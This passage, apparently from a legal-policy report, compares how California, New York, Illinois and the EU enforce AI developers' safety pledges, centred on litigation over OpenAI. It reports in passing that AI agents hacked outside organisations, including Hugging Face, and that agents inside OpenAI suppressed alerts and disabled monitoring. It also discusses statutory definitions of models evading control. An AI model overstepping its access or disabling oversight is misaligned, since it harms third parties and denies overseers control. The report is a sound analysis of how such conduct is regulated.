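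OpenAI could also argue that its reports about testing contribute to scientific and political debate and are not commercial speech. The trial court must follow *Kasky v. Nike*, which makes that argument harder to make about anything OpenAI told customers than about a technical paper written for other researchers.

OpenAI could also argue that the statements did not matter to customers. It has said that the July incident did not affect customer data or how its products worked, and it could say that someone choosing a chatbot does not care how the company isolates its research experiments. This argument is more plausible for casual users of ChatGPT than for businesses that let OpenAI's agents into their computer systems.

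The claim about monitoring looks like California's best argument on deception. OpenAI has already conceded some of the facts behind it, and it is easier to establish whether a company watches its agents than whether its sandbox was good enough. The state still has to produce a specific statement that the concession contradicts.

### The investigation and the case so far

California Attorney General Bonta's office announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The office alleges that OpenAI responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling. Myrow reported that the company says it has briefed the office several times and has not identified any other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

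Even this disputed investigation produced a figure that outsiders lacked, more than 80 incidents. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the lawsuit might lead to a fuller account of what happened through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. He also said a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better. But much of the evidence may never become public if the parties settle before trial.

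Bonta repeated his accusations in his weekly newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Coverage up to that point reported no responding court filing from OpenAI and no ruling. A defendant in California usually has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so it is too early to draw conclusions from this.

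Other states may follow. Fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and demanded that it stop the tests responsible until it could show that it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The group believes OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Most of them represent Republican-led states, while Bonta is a Democrat, so interest in these cases crosses party lines.

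### The suits over harm to ChatGPT's users

Florida filed the first state lawsuit against OpenAI on 1 June 2026, naming five OpenAI companies and chief executive Sam Altman. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026). The suit challenges OpenAI's marketing of ChatGPT as safe. Florida alleges that the chatbot gave minors dangerous content, facilitated violence and made users dependent on it, according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*. Attorney General James Uthmeier also accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings, the Associated Press reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*.

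Florida should find it easier than California to show that the statements mattered to customers, because a parent deciding whether to let a child use ChatGPT cares whether it is safe for children. But "safe" is a much less precise claim than one about how a company monitors its tests. No product is free of all risk, so Florida has to show what ordinary people would have understood OpenAI to mean and why the product fell short of it. The internal warnings could help if they show that OpenAI knew of serious dangers and concealed them in its marketing. Florida also has less need to prove deception, because its negligence and product-liability counts do not require a misleading statement.

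The suits that OpenAI answered publicly in October are also about users. The states allege that ChatGPT harms children, and that it deceives adults by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. They also say that it feigns compassion while preying on teenagers and vulnerable people, according to the Associated Press. By that account, much of the alleged deception occurs in ChatGPT's conversations with users rather than in OpenAI's published safety statements. A court could accept the states' argument without deciding whether a developer must keep its promises about testing.

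OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model. The statement about existing protections is a factual claim about a product on sale, made to people who might use it or let their children use it. If the protections did not exist or did not work as described, a state would have a more direct deception case than California has over the sandboxes. The promise to keep improving the model would be much harder to enforce because OpenAI did not say what it would change or by when.

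## The view that a law should hold each company to its own published policy

To win a deception case over a broken safety pledge, a state has to prove that the company's words were likely to mislead people about something that mattered to them. An own-policy law makes it unlawful for a company to break its own published policy, so the state has to prove only what the policy required and what the company did.

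A developer that skipped the outside tests it promised in its framework therefore could not defend itself by arguing that its customers never read the framework, or that they choose chatbots based on price and quality.

Supporters want the company to write the rules because it knows its systems best. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a panel of experts that advised Governor Gavin Newsom, wrote in 2025 that frontier labs "possess the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks" (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). A legislature that specified the tests itself would have less information, and its tests might soon be out of date. The state's job would be to make sure the company still follows its rules when they become inconvenient, for example when a competitor is about to release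 a better model.

This approach also weakens the incentive that deception law gives companies to promise less. California's SB 53, a law of this kind, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework covering a set list of subjects, so they cannot avoid liability by staying silent. The California Legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all developers were reporting enough to protect the public.

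### California's online privacy law

California had tried the same idea on websites two decades earlier. The California Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003 (CalOPPA) responded to worries that people were avoiding online shops because they had little protection against abuse of their data. A legislative analysis summed up the bill as "Any policy will do", because a company needed only to have a policy and follow it.

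*Business and Professions Code Section 22575* (Justia, 2023) requires a commercial website or online service that collects personal information about Californians to post its privacy policy conspicuously. The policy must list the kinds of information the company collects and the kinds of third parties that may receive it, explain how the company announces changes to the policy, and give an effective date. These rules do not limit what the company may collect or share. A site that announced it would sell customers' addresses to anyone would satisfy CalOPPA, though it might break other laws. A company that has posted no policy violates the duty to post only if it fails to post one within 30 days after receiving notice.

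The next section of the code makes it unlawful for a company to break its posted policy either "knowingly and willfully" or "negligently and materially" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22576*). If a company deliberately gives away one customer's phone number against its policy, it breaks the law however minor the matter. If it does so carelessly, it breaks the law only if the breach is material. On the plain wording, a company that took reasonable care is not liable, even for a serious breach.

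CalOPPA has no enforcement clause of its own, so the state has relied on the Unfair Competition Law (UCL). In December 2012, after giving notice in October, Attorney General Kamala Harris used the UCL to sue Delta Air Lines over its smartphone app. Customers had downloaded the app millions of times, and it allegedly collected their names, card numbers, locations and photographs. Delta's website had a privacy policy, but the state said it mentioned neither the app nor the collection of locations and photographs. Harris alleged both that the app lacked a privacy policy and that it violated the one on Delta's website.

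The state lost, and no court decided whether Delta had broken its policy. In *The People ex rel. Kamala Harris v. Delta Air Lines, Inc.* (2016), the California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of the case because the federal Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stops states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. Passengers used the app to check in and rebook flights, so a law about its privacy policy was related to Delta's services. Federal courts had already rejected, for the same reason, consumer-protection claims by passengers who accused JetBlue, American and Northwest of sharing data in breach of their own policies. Because neither side had argued the point, the California court assumed that the state could use the UCL to enforce CalOPPA.

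In an argument that matters beyond airlines, Harris said that CalOPPA was only a "disclosure regime" because a company had broad discretion over what its policy said and then simply had to follow it. The judges disagreed, calling the law "prescriptive" because it controls how companies behave, unlike a law that merely gives effect to bargains between a company and its customers. They also worried that Delta might have to design a different app for each state. The state said Delta had posted a policy for the app within a day of the lawsuit, but this did not change the judges' decision.

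Congress has not passed a similar statute to shield AI developers from state law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress did override state AI safety laws, the Delta ruling suggests that California could not save SB 53 by arguing that it only makes companies keep their own promises.

Europe has applied a similar idea to online platforms' rules about what users may post. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain those rules in their terms and to apply them diligently, objectively and proportionately. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires the largest services to have systems designed to remove the kinds of content their terms say they will remove. Both laws leave platforms considerable freedom to decide which lawful posts to forbid. Susan Lloyd, who could not hold Facebook to its Community Standards in a California court, could have complained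 to a regulator in the EU.

### How SB 53 came to rely on companies' own rules

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). Its design was partly a political compromise. In 2024 the Legislature passed SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener. That bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire outside auditors. Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought regulation had to keep pace with the technology.

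SB 53 dropped those rules. The Assembly committee called the bill "very light-touch" and noted that it did not prescribe particular standards for what companies disclosed. Anthropic and a coalition of civil society, labour and AI safety groups supported the bill. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

The statute, which AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires only large frontier developers to have a framework. The 10^26 operations that make a company a frontier developer include later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, and a company counts as soon as it starts training such a model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier draft set this threshold at $100 million. An investor-funded start-up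 with few sales could therefore release an extremely capable model without a framework.

The framework has to deal only with catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

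- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

This definition leaves out much of what AI companies promise. A pledge to protect children from harmful conversations or to label AI-generated pictures is not normally about catastrophic risk. SB 53 also does not turn every statement about catastrophic risk into a duty. If a developer promises extra tests in a blog post but leaves them out of its framework, the statute probably does not require those tests, although the promise could still support a deception claim.

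### The duty to follow the framework

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The statute lists ten subjects the framework must address but leaves most decisions about them to the company.

| What the framework must address | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| National and international standards and industry best practice | Which standards to use and how closely to follow them |
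| Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Where to set the thresholds and how to test for them |
| Mitigations for those risks | Which safeguards to use and how much risk is acceptable |
| Review before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company | Who makes the decision and on what grounds |
| Use of outsiders to assess risks and safeguards | Whom to use and how much access to give them |
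| Updates to the framework | What triggers an update, apart from a compulsory yearly review |
| Security of unreleased model weights | How strong the protection is |
| Critical safety incidents | How to find them and respond, apart from reporting them to the state |
| Internal governance | Who is responsible for carrying out the framework |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models, including models that get round oversight | How to assess and manage those risks |

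The list requires a company to address each subject but sets no minimum standard for any of them. The committee's analysis describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer might satisfy the item on outside assessors by saying that it uses none. It also would not have to stop training a dangerous model unless its own framework required it.

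The words "comply with" turn the company's choices into legal duties. Without them, a developer could meet its obligations by publishing an impressive document and then ignoring it, and the state would again have to argue that the developer had been deceptive. Under the penalty clause, failing to comply with the framework is a separate violation from failing to publish one. Anyone can compare a company's conduct with its framework, as a watchdog group did when it accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. But only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

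SB 53 looks stricter here than CalOPPA, which excuses a company that breaks its policy despite taking reasonable care. SB 53's text has no such excuse, and its duty to comply does not mention any state of mind. A developer that missed a promised test because of an honest mix-up would apparently still be in breach, although the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

The company writes its own framework and can revise it at any time, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

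### The ban on false statements

SB 53 also bars every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large frontier developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks.

This ban overlaps with deception law but doesn't mention consumers, so the Attorney General would not have to show that a reasonable customer would have read the statement or cared about it when choosing a product. The ban could therefore cover a false claim in a technical report for other researchers, which would be hard to challenge in a consumer-protection suit. The statute does not define "materially" false, so a court would have to decide whose judgement the falsehood must be able to affect.

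In another respect, SB 53's ban is more lenient than ordinary deception law. It exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, whereas the FTC can treat a sincere claim as deceptive if it is misleading. Legislators added this exception while narrowing the bill to address opponents' concerns.

Both conditions must be met. Suppose a chief executive announces that a new model has passed every test in the framework, relying on a careful staff report that later turns out to be wrong. The exception would probably protect the company. It probably would not if she sincerely believed the tests had happened but never asked anyone. Even where it applies, the exception covers only the statement, so a company that did not run the tests its framework required has still failed to comply with the framework.

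A developer that avoids liability under this exception may still face a UCL claim over the same statement. SB 53's duties add to those in other laws, and the statute expressly preserves existing remedies.

### Transparency reports and incident reports

A law that holds a company to its own policy is of little use if nobody can tell whether the company has complied. SB 53 addresses this partly by requiring developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only include the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, the company's website and a way to contact the company.

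A large frontier developer must also summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow the framework. It can include these summaries in the system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a new model. The summaries are the most useful part of SB 53 for detecting a breach. If a company promises outside testing for biological risks in its framework but mentions none in its summary, a reader can see the discrepancy. If the company falsely claims that the testing took place, it risks liability for the false statement as well as for the missing test.

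The company still controls much of what outsiders see. It may redact its framework and reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. That record would help the Attorney General in a later case, but members of the public still could not see any promises the company had redacted.

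The public sees even less of what a company does with a model before release. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Employees who work on these risks may know much more, and SB 53 protects them if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General.

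Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
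- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

These definitions are narrow enough that a model could break into another company's computers without creating a duty to report. The attack on Hugging Face may have been such a case, since press accounts describe no deaths or injuries and no damage approaching $1 billion. OpenAI later admitted that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, which comes closer to meeting the fourth definition. The state would still have to show that those agents used deception and that their behaviour demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

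A company can promise more than SB 53 requires. If OpenAI's framework committed it to telling affected organisations about any intrusion within a day, the duty to comply with the framework would make that promise enforceable, but SB 53 does not require OpenAI to include it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York first tried a different approach. In June 2025, its legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* described this rule while the bill awaited the governor's decision. A court applying the rule would have had to decide how much risk was reasonable, whatever the company's policy said.

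Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators. She signed the resulting amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original text with language modelled closely on SB 53 and dropped the ban on unreasonable risk (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

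The amended act clearly binds a developer to its own framework. It uses the same four verbs as California's law, including "comply with", and applies to developers above the same computing and revenue thresholds. As in California, failure to comply with the framework is a separate violation. The act also copies California's ten subjects, ban on false statements and good-faith exception.

New York requires slightly more from the document itself. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each one. A framework full of general principles might therefore satisfy California but not New York. New York also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so.

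The larger difference is that New York is creating a dedicated office inside its Department of Financial Services. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with this office and paid its share of the scheme's running costs. The statement covers ownership and contact details rather than safety, but the payments give New York a supervisor with its own funding. Private parties cannot sue under the act, so a company's customers or neighbours could not use it to enforce the company's framework if the Attorney General declined to.

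### The Illinois audit

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It requires large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

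Illinois's wording on frameworks may differ from California's and New York's. According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), large developers must "create, implement, publish, and annually update" a framework. The summary does not mention a duty to "comply with" it. The practical difference may be small, because a developer that ignored its framework could hardly claim to have implemented it. But the summary does not make clear whether breaking the framework is a separate violation, as it is in the other two states.

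The audit mainly helps to detect violations. In California and New York, the state depends largely on what the developer reports, on employees who come forward and on incidents that outsiders notice. The law firm Akerman observed that neither state has a clear way to verify that a developer complies with its own framework. An auditor in Illinois will have to check whether the company follows its stated protocols, and the act includes rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results. An auditor with good access could ask for the records of a promised test instead of relying on the company's summary of it.

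An audit of this kind does not test whether the framework is good. A company that promises only to run one easy test before each release, and does so, should pass. Akerman compared the act to federal securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. The developer also chooses and presumably pays its auditor, so a lenient auditor might win more business, as has happened in financial auditing.

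California and New York had both considered compulsory audits. California legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 when they narrowed SB 53, and New York's final RAISE Act also omits third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). California returned to the subject in September 2026 with two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers that volunteered, and AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency. Unlike the Illinois requirement that every large developer have its work checked, those proposals concerned only who may do the checking.

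### OpenAI's call to amend SB 53

In August 2026, the month after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development to stop models from bypassing a company's internal controls. Engadget called this a "surprising 180" because OpenAI had opposed earlier AI safety legislation in California.

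The proposal addresses a gap in SB 53. The law already requires a developer's framework to cover risks from internal use, including models that circumvent oversight, but only where the risk is catastrophic. It also lets the developer decide how closely to monitor a model in training. A company that promised little monitoring could comply with its framework while its agents broke into someone else's systems.

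OpenAI's amendment would require monitoring regardless of what a company's framework promised, so on this subject a leading developer was asking the state to write part of the rule itself. Supporters of own-policy laws could accept that and keep their main argument, since the state can set a minimum where experience has shown one is needed and still hold each company to anything further it promises. But the amendment would make SB 53 less like CalOPPA, which lets a company choose any policy.

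## The view that companies should sign a code backed by a regulator

SB 53 lets each company decide what its framework will require, so a developer can reduce its obligations by promising less. The European Union's AI Act instead gives the companies behind the most advanced models general legal duties to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties that the regulator accepts. A company can refuse to sign the code, but the duties still apply to it.

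The main argument for this model is that neither a legislature nor a single company writes the detail. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts drafted the code after consulting companies and other interested groups, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign the code or a chapter of it therefore make the same commitments as their competitors, so a careful developer has less reason to fear that a rival will gain an advantage by promising less.

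### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

According to the European Commission, the EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Every such company must document its model, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These duties are set out in the Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the Act's text as of July 2026.

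Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how good the security must be.

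These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, TechInformed reported.

### What a signature changes

Article 53(4) lets a company rely on a code of practice to show that it complies with the Act, until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (an official technical standard for the same duties). Article 55 has a matching clause for the duties on systemic risk. Under Article 56, the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) and a board of member states' representatives assess whether a code covers both sets of duties. The Commission and the board have confirmed that this code is adequate.

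A company that signs mainly gains predictability, because it knows roughly what the regulator will ask to see. When the AI Office invited companies to sign, it said it would focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhered to the code (European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025)).

Wharton's *EU AI Act Update* slightly overstates the protection the code offers by comparing it to a "safe harbor", the American term for a rule that tells companies what conduct will keep them out of legal trouble. Under Article 53(4), only a harmonised standard gives a company a legal presumption that it complies. The code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI Models Published* pointed out to clients. In principle, the Commission could find that a signatory had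 followed the code and still breached the Act.

The reverse is also true, because a company that departs from the code does not automatically break the law. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that has intentionally or negligently done one of four things:

- infringed the Act
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
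- failed to comply with a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation

Suppose a signatory's framework promises that outside experts will test each new model for its ability to hack, and the company releases one without those tests. The Commission would first look at this departure from the code. The company could no longer rely on the code to show that it had evaluated the model adequately, so it would have to show this another way. If it could not, it would have infringed Article 55, and the Commission could fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But if its own staff had run equally good tests, it might not have breached the Act, even though it broke its promise.

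The Commission must also take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine under Article 101, which does not specify whether they should raise or lower the amount. A company that had kept most of its commitments could more reasonably ask for a lower fine than one that had signed the code and then ignored it.

A company that has not signed must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. It could do this with its own framework. In guidelines issued in 2025, the Commission suggested that such a company compare its measures with the code's and explain the gaps, and warned that the company might receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The code is therefore likely to be the benchmark even for companies that reject it.

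The Commission can go further by approving a code through another legal act, giving it "general validity" throughout the EU, although the Act does not define that term. If the experts had failed to finish an adequate code by August 2025, Article 56 would have allowed the Commission to write common rules itself. That gave companies a reason to help produce a code they could accept.

### The Safety and Security chapter

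The code has three chapters, and the one on safety and security is closest to the voluntary pledges of 2023 and 2024. It applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Like the Seoul commitments, it centres on a safety framework, but it is stricter about what the framework contains and who can read it.

A signatory has to write a framework covering at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers, usually based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. It describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when a model will get there. The company still decides where to set the tiers, so two signatories could accept quite different levels of danger.

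The signatory must then follow the framework. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has judged the systemic risks to be acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it must act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. The Seoul companies similarly promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control, but nobody had the legal power to question their judgement.

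The chapter also requires independent outside evaluators to test a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception may matter because few organisations can test whether an advanced model could help someone make biological weapons.

The chapter differs most from SB 53 in its reporting duties. A signatory must give the AI Office its framework within five business days of completing it, and again after each update. Before releasing a model, it normally has to submit a model report with the results of its risk assessment, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. It has to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Comparing a developer's conduct with its framework therefore falls largely to the AI Office.

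The deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to make an initial report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day category includes cyberattacks even if nobody is hurt, so an incident like the attack on Hugging Face is more likely to be reportable under the code than under SB 53. However, Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* noted that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear, which gives companies some leeway.

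### Which companies signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. No Chinese company was on the list when the Commission first published it in August 2025, according to TechInformed.

Some signatories had reservations. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, worried that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe, particularly where they delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets. Mistral had joined Airbus and the bank BNP Paribas in asking for a two-year delay to the underlying rules, which the Commission refused. Civil society groups, by contrast, complained that lobbying had weakened the code's protections on transparency and copyright.

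Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. If he is right, signatories take on more than the Act requires, but the extra burden is smaller than it looks because the Commission cannot fine a company merely for breaking commitments that go beyond the Act. A better argument for Meta's position is the practical one that if AI Office staff check signatories against the code every day, they may come to treat everything in it as the legal minimum.

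xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and accused the rest of the code of overreach. It must therefore prove by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. For safety pledges, xAI's partial signature counts for more than it might seem, because it made the same commitments on dangerous capabilities as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Meta did not.

### Commitments that the Commission can make binding

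Signing the code does not make a developer's promises legally binding, but Article 93(3) provides a way to make some of them so. The Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or recall a model. Before the Commission makes such a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk during that dialogue, the Commission may make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action (European Commission's *Article 93*).

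The Commission has used a similar power over online platforms under the Digital Services Act. In April 2024, TikTok launched the app TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, which they could exchange for rewards such as gift vouchers. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of a feature like this before they launch it. On 22 April the Commission opened a case because it suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed whether the scheme would be addictive, especially for children. It also threatened to suspend the scheme.

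TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. It then offered to withdraw them from the EU permanently and not to launch another programme that would get round the withdrawal. On 5 August 2024 the Commission made both commitments binding and closed the case, 105 days after opening it. This spared the Commission from having to prove that the scheme was addictive, and TikTok from having to admit it. If TikTok brought the rewards back, the Commission would need to show only that TikTok had broken its commitment, which would be a finable breach of the Digital Services Act.

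The same procedure could work for an AI safety pledge. A developer under investigation might offer to test hacking agents only on computers with no connection to the internet. Once the Commission had made that offer binding, it would have to establish only whether a test machine was online, rather than whether the developer's precautions were adequate. Compliance would be harder to check than in the TikTok Lite case, though. Anyone with a phone could see whether TikTok's rewards had returned, but the Commission would need access to the developer's records or premises to know how it ran its tests.

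The AI Act is also less clear than the Digital Services Act about the penalty for breaching a binding commitment. The Digital Services Act expressly lists such a breach as a ground for a fine, whereas Article 101 of the AI Act lists only failure to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93". A company could argue that a commitment it volunteered is not a measure the Commission requested. The Commission partly addressed this problem in July 2026 by adopting procedural rules that let it reopen a closed case if a company does not respect its binding commitments (European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026)). In the reopened case, however, the Commission might still have to prove the original infringement.

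Article 93(3) also depends on the company making an offer, so the Commission cannot pick a pledge from a developer's website and declare it binding. Its bargaining power, as with TikTok, comes from what it could do without an agreement. More recently, the Commission closed a case against Facebook and Instagram after Meta promised, among other things, to make illegal content easier to report, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*.

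### The disinformation code

The EU had already brought one voluntary code under a law. Online platforms and advertisers agreed the Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018 and strengthened it in 2022. Its signatories promised, among other things, to stop disinformation from earning advertising money and to work with fact-checkers. In February 2025 the Commission and a board of national regulators recognised it as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, and this took effect on 1 July.

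Companies can still choose whether to sign, but signing now has legal consequences. The largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year, and the auditors check whether signatories have kept their commitments under the code. The Commission can also use the code as a benchmark when it judges whether a platform has done enough to reduce the risk of disinformation.

Twitter, now X, left the code in May 2023, about three months before the main duties of the Digital Services Act began to apply to it. Google stayed, but in January 2025 it told the Commission that it would not adopt the code's fact-checking commitments for its search engine or YouTube. Both companies still had a legal duty under the Act to deal with risks, but they were no longer bound by specific promises that an auditor could have checked.

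Some companies will cut back their promises as a voluntary text moves closer to law. This is less of a risk for the AI code because the duties it spells out were already in the Act when companies signed. A signatory also has to accept or reject a whole chapter, whereas the disinformation code let companies choose individual commitments. A developer can still leave the AI code altogether, but it would then have to persuade the Commission that its own measures were just as adequate.

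### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission expanded the AI Office by 38 people, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. The AI Office planned to keep relying first on informal talks with developers, called "technical compliance dialogues", and to use its formal powers where those talks were not enough (European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

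The Commission has extensive formal powers. Under the July procedural rules, it can demand access to a model's weights and to everything the developer's employees can see. It can also require the developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the evaluators. In an urgent case, it can block a model from the market before opening proceedings if it has initial evidence of an infringement.

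The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, external evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal talks. Press reports such as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) applied the figure of 30 to all the requests, which makes the safety inquiry sound wider than it probably was.

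In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission was also building its own secure test environments so it would not have to rely on what companies told it.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing the Euronews report, said both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the first requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break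 out of. She did not name the companies in her speech in Dublin that day, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* also identified them.

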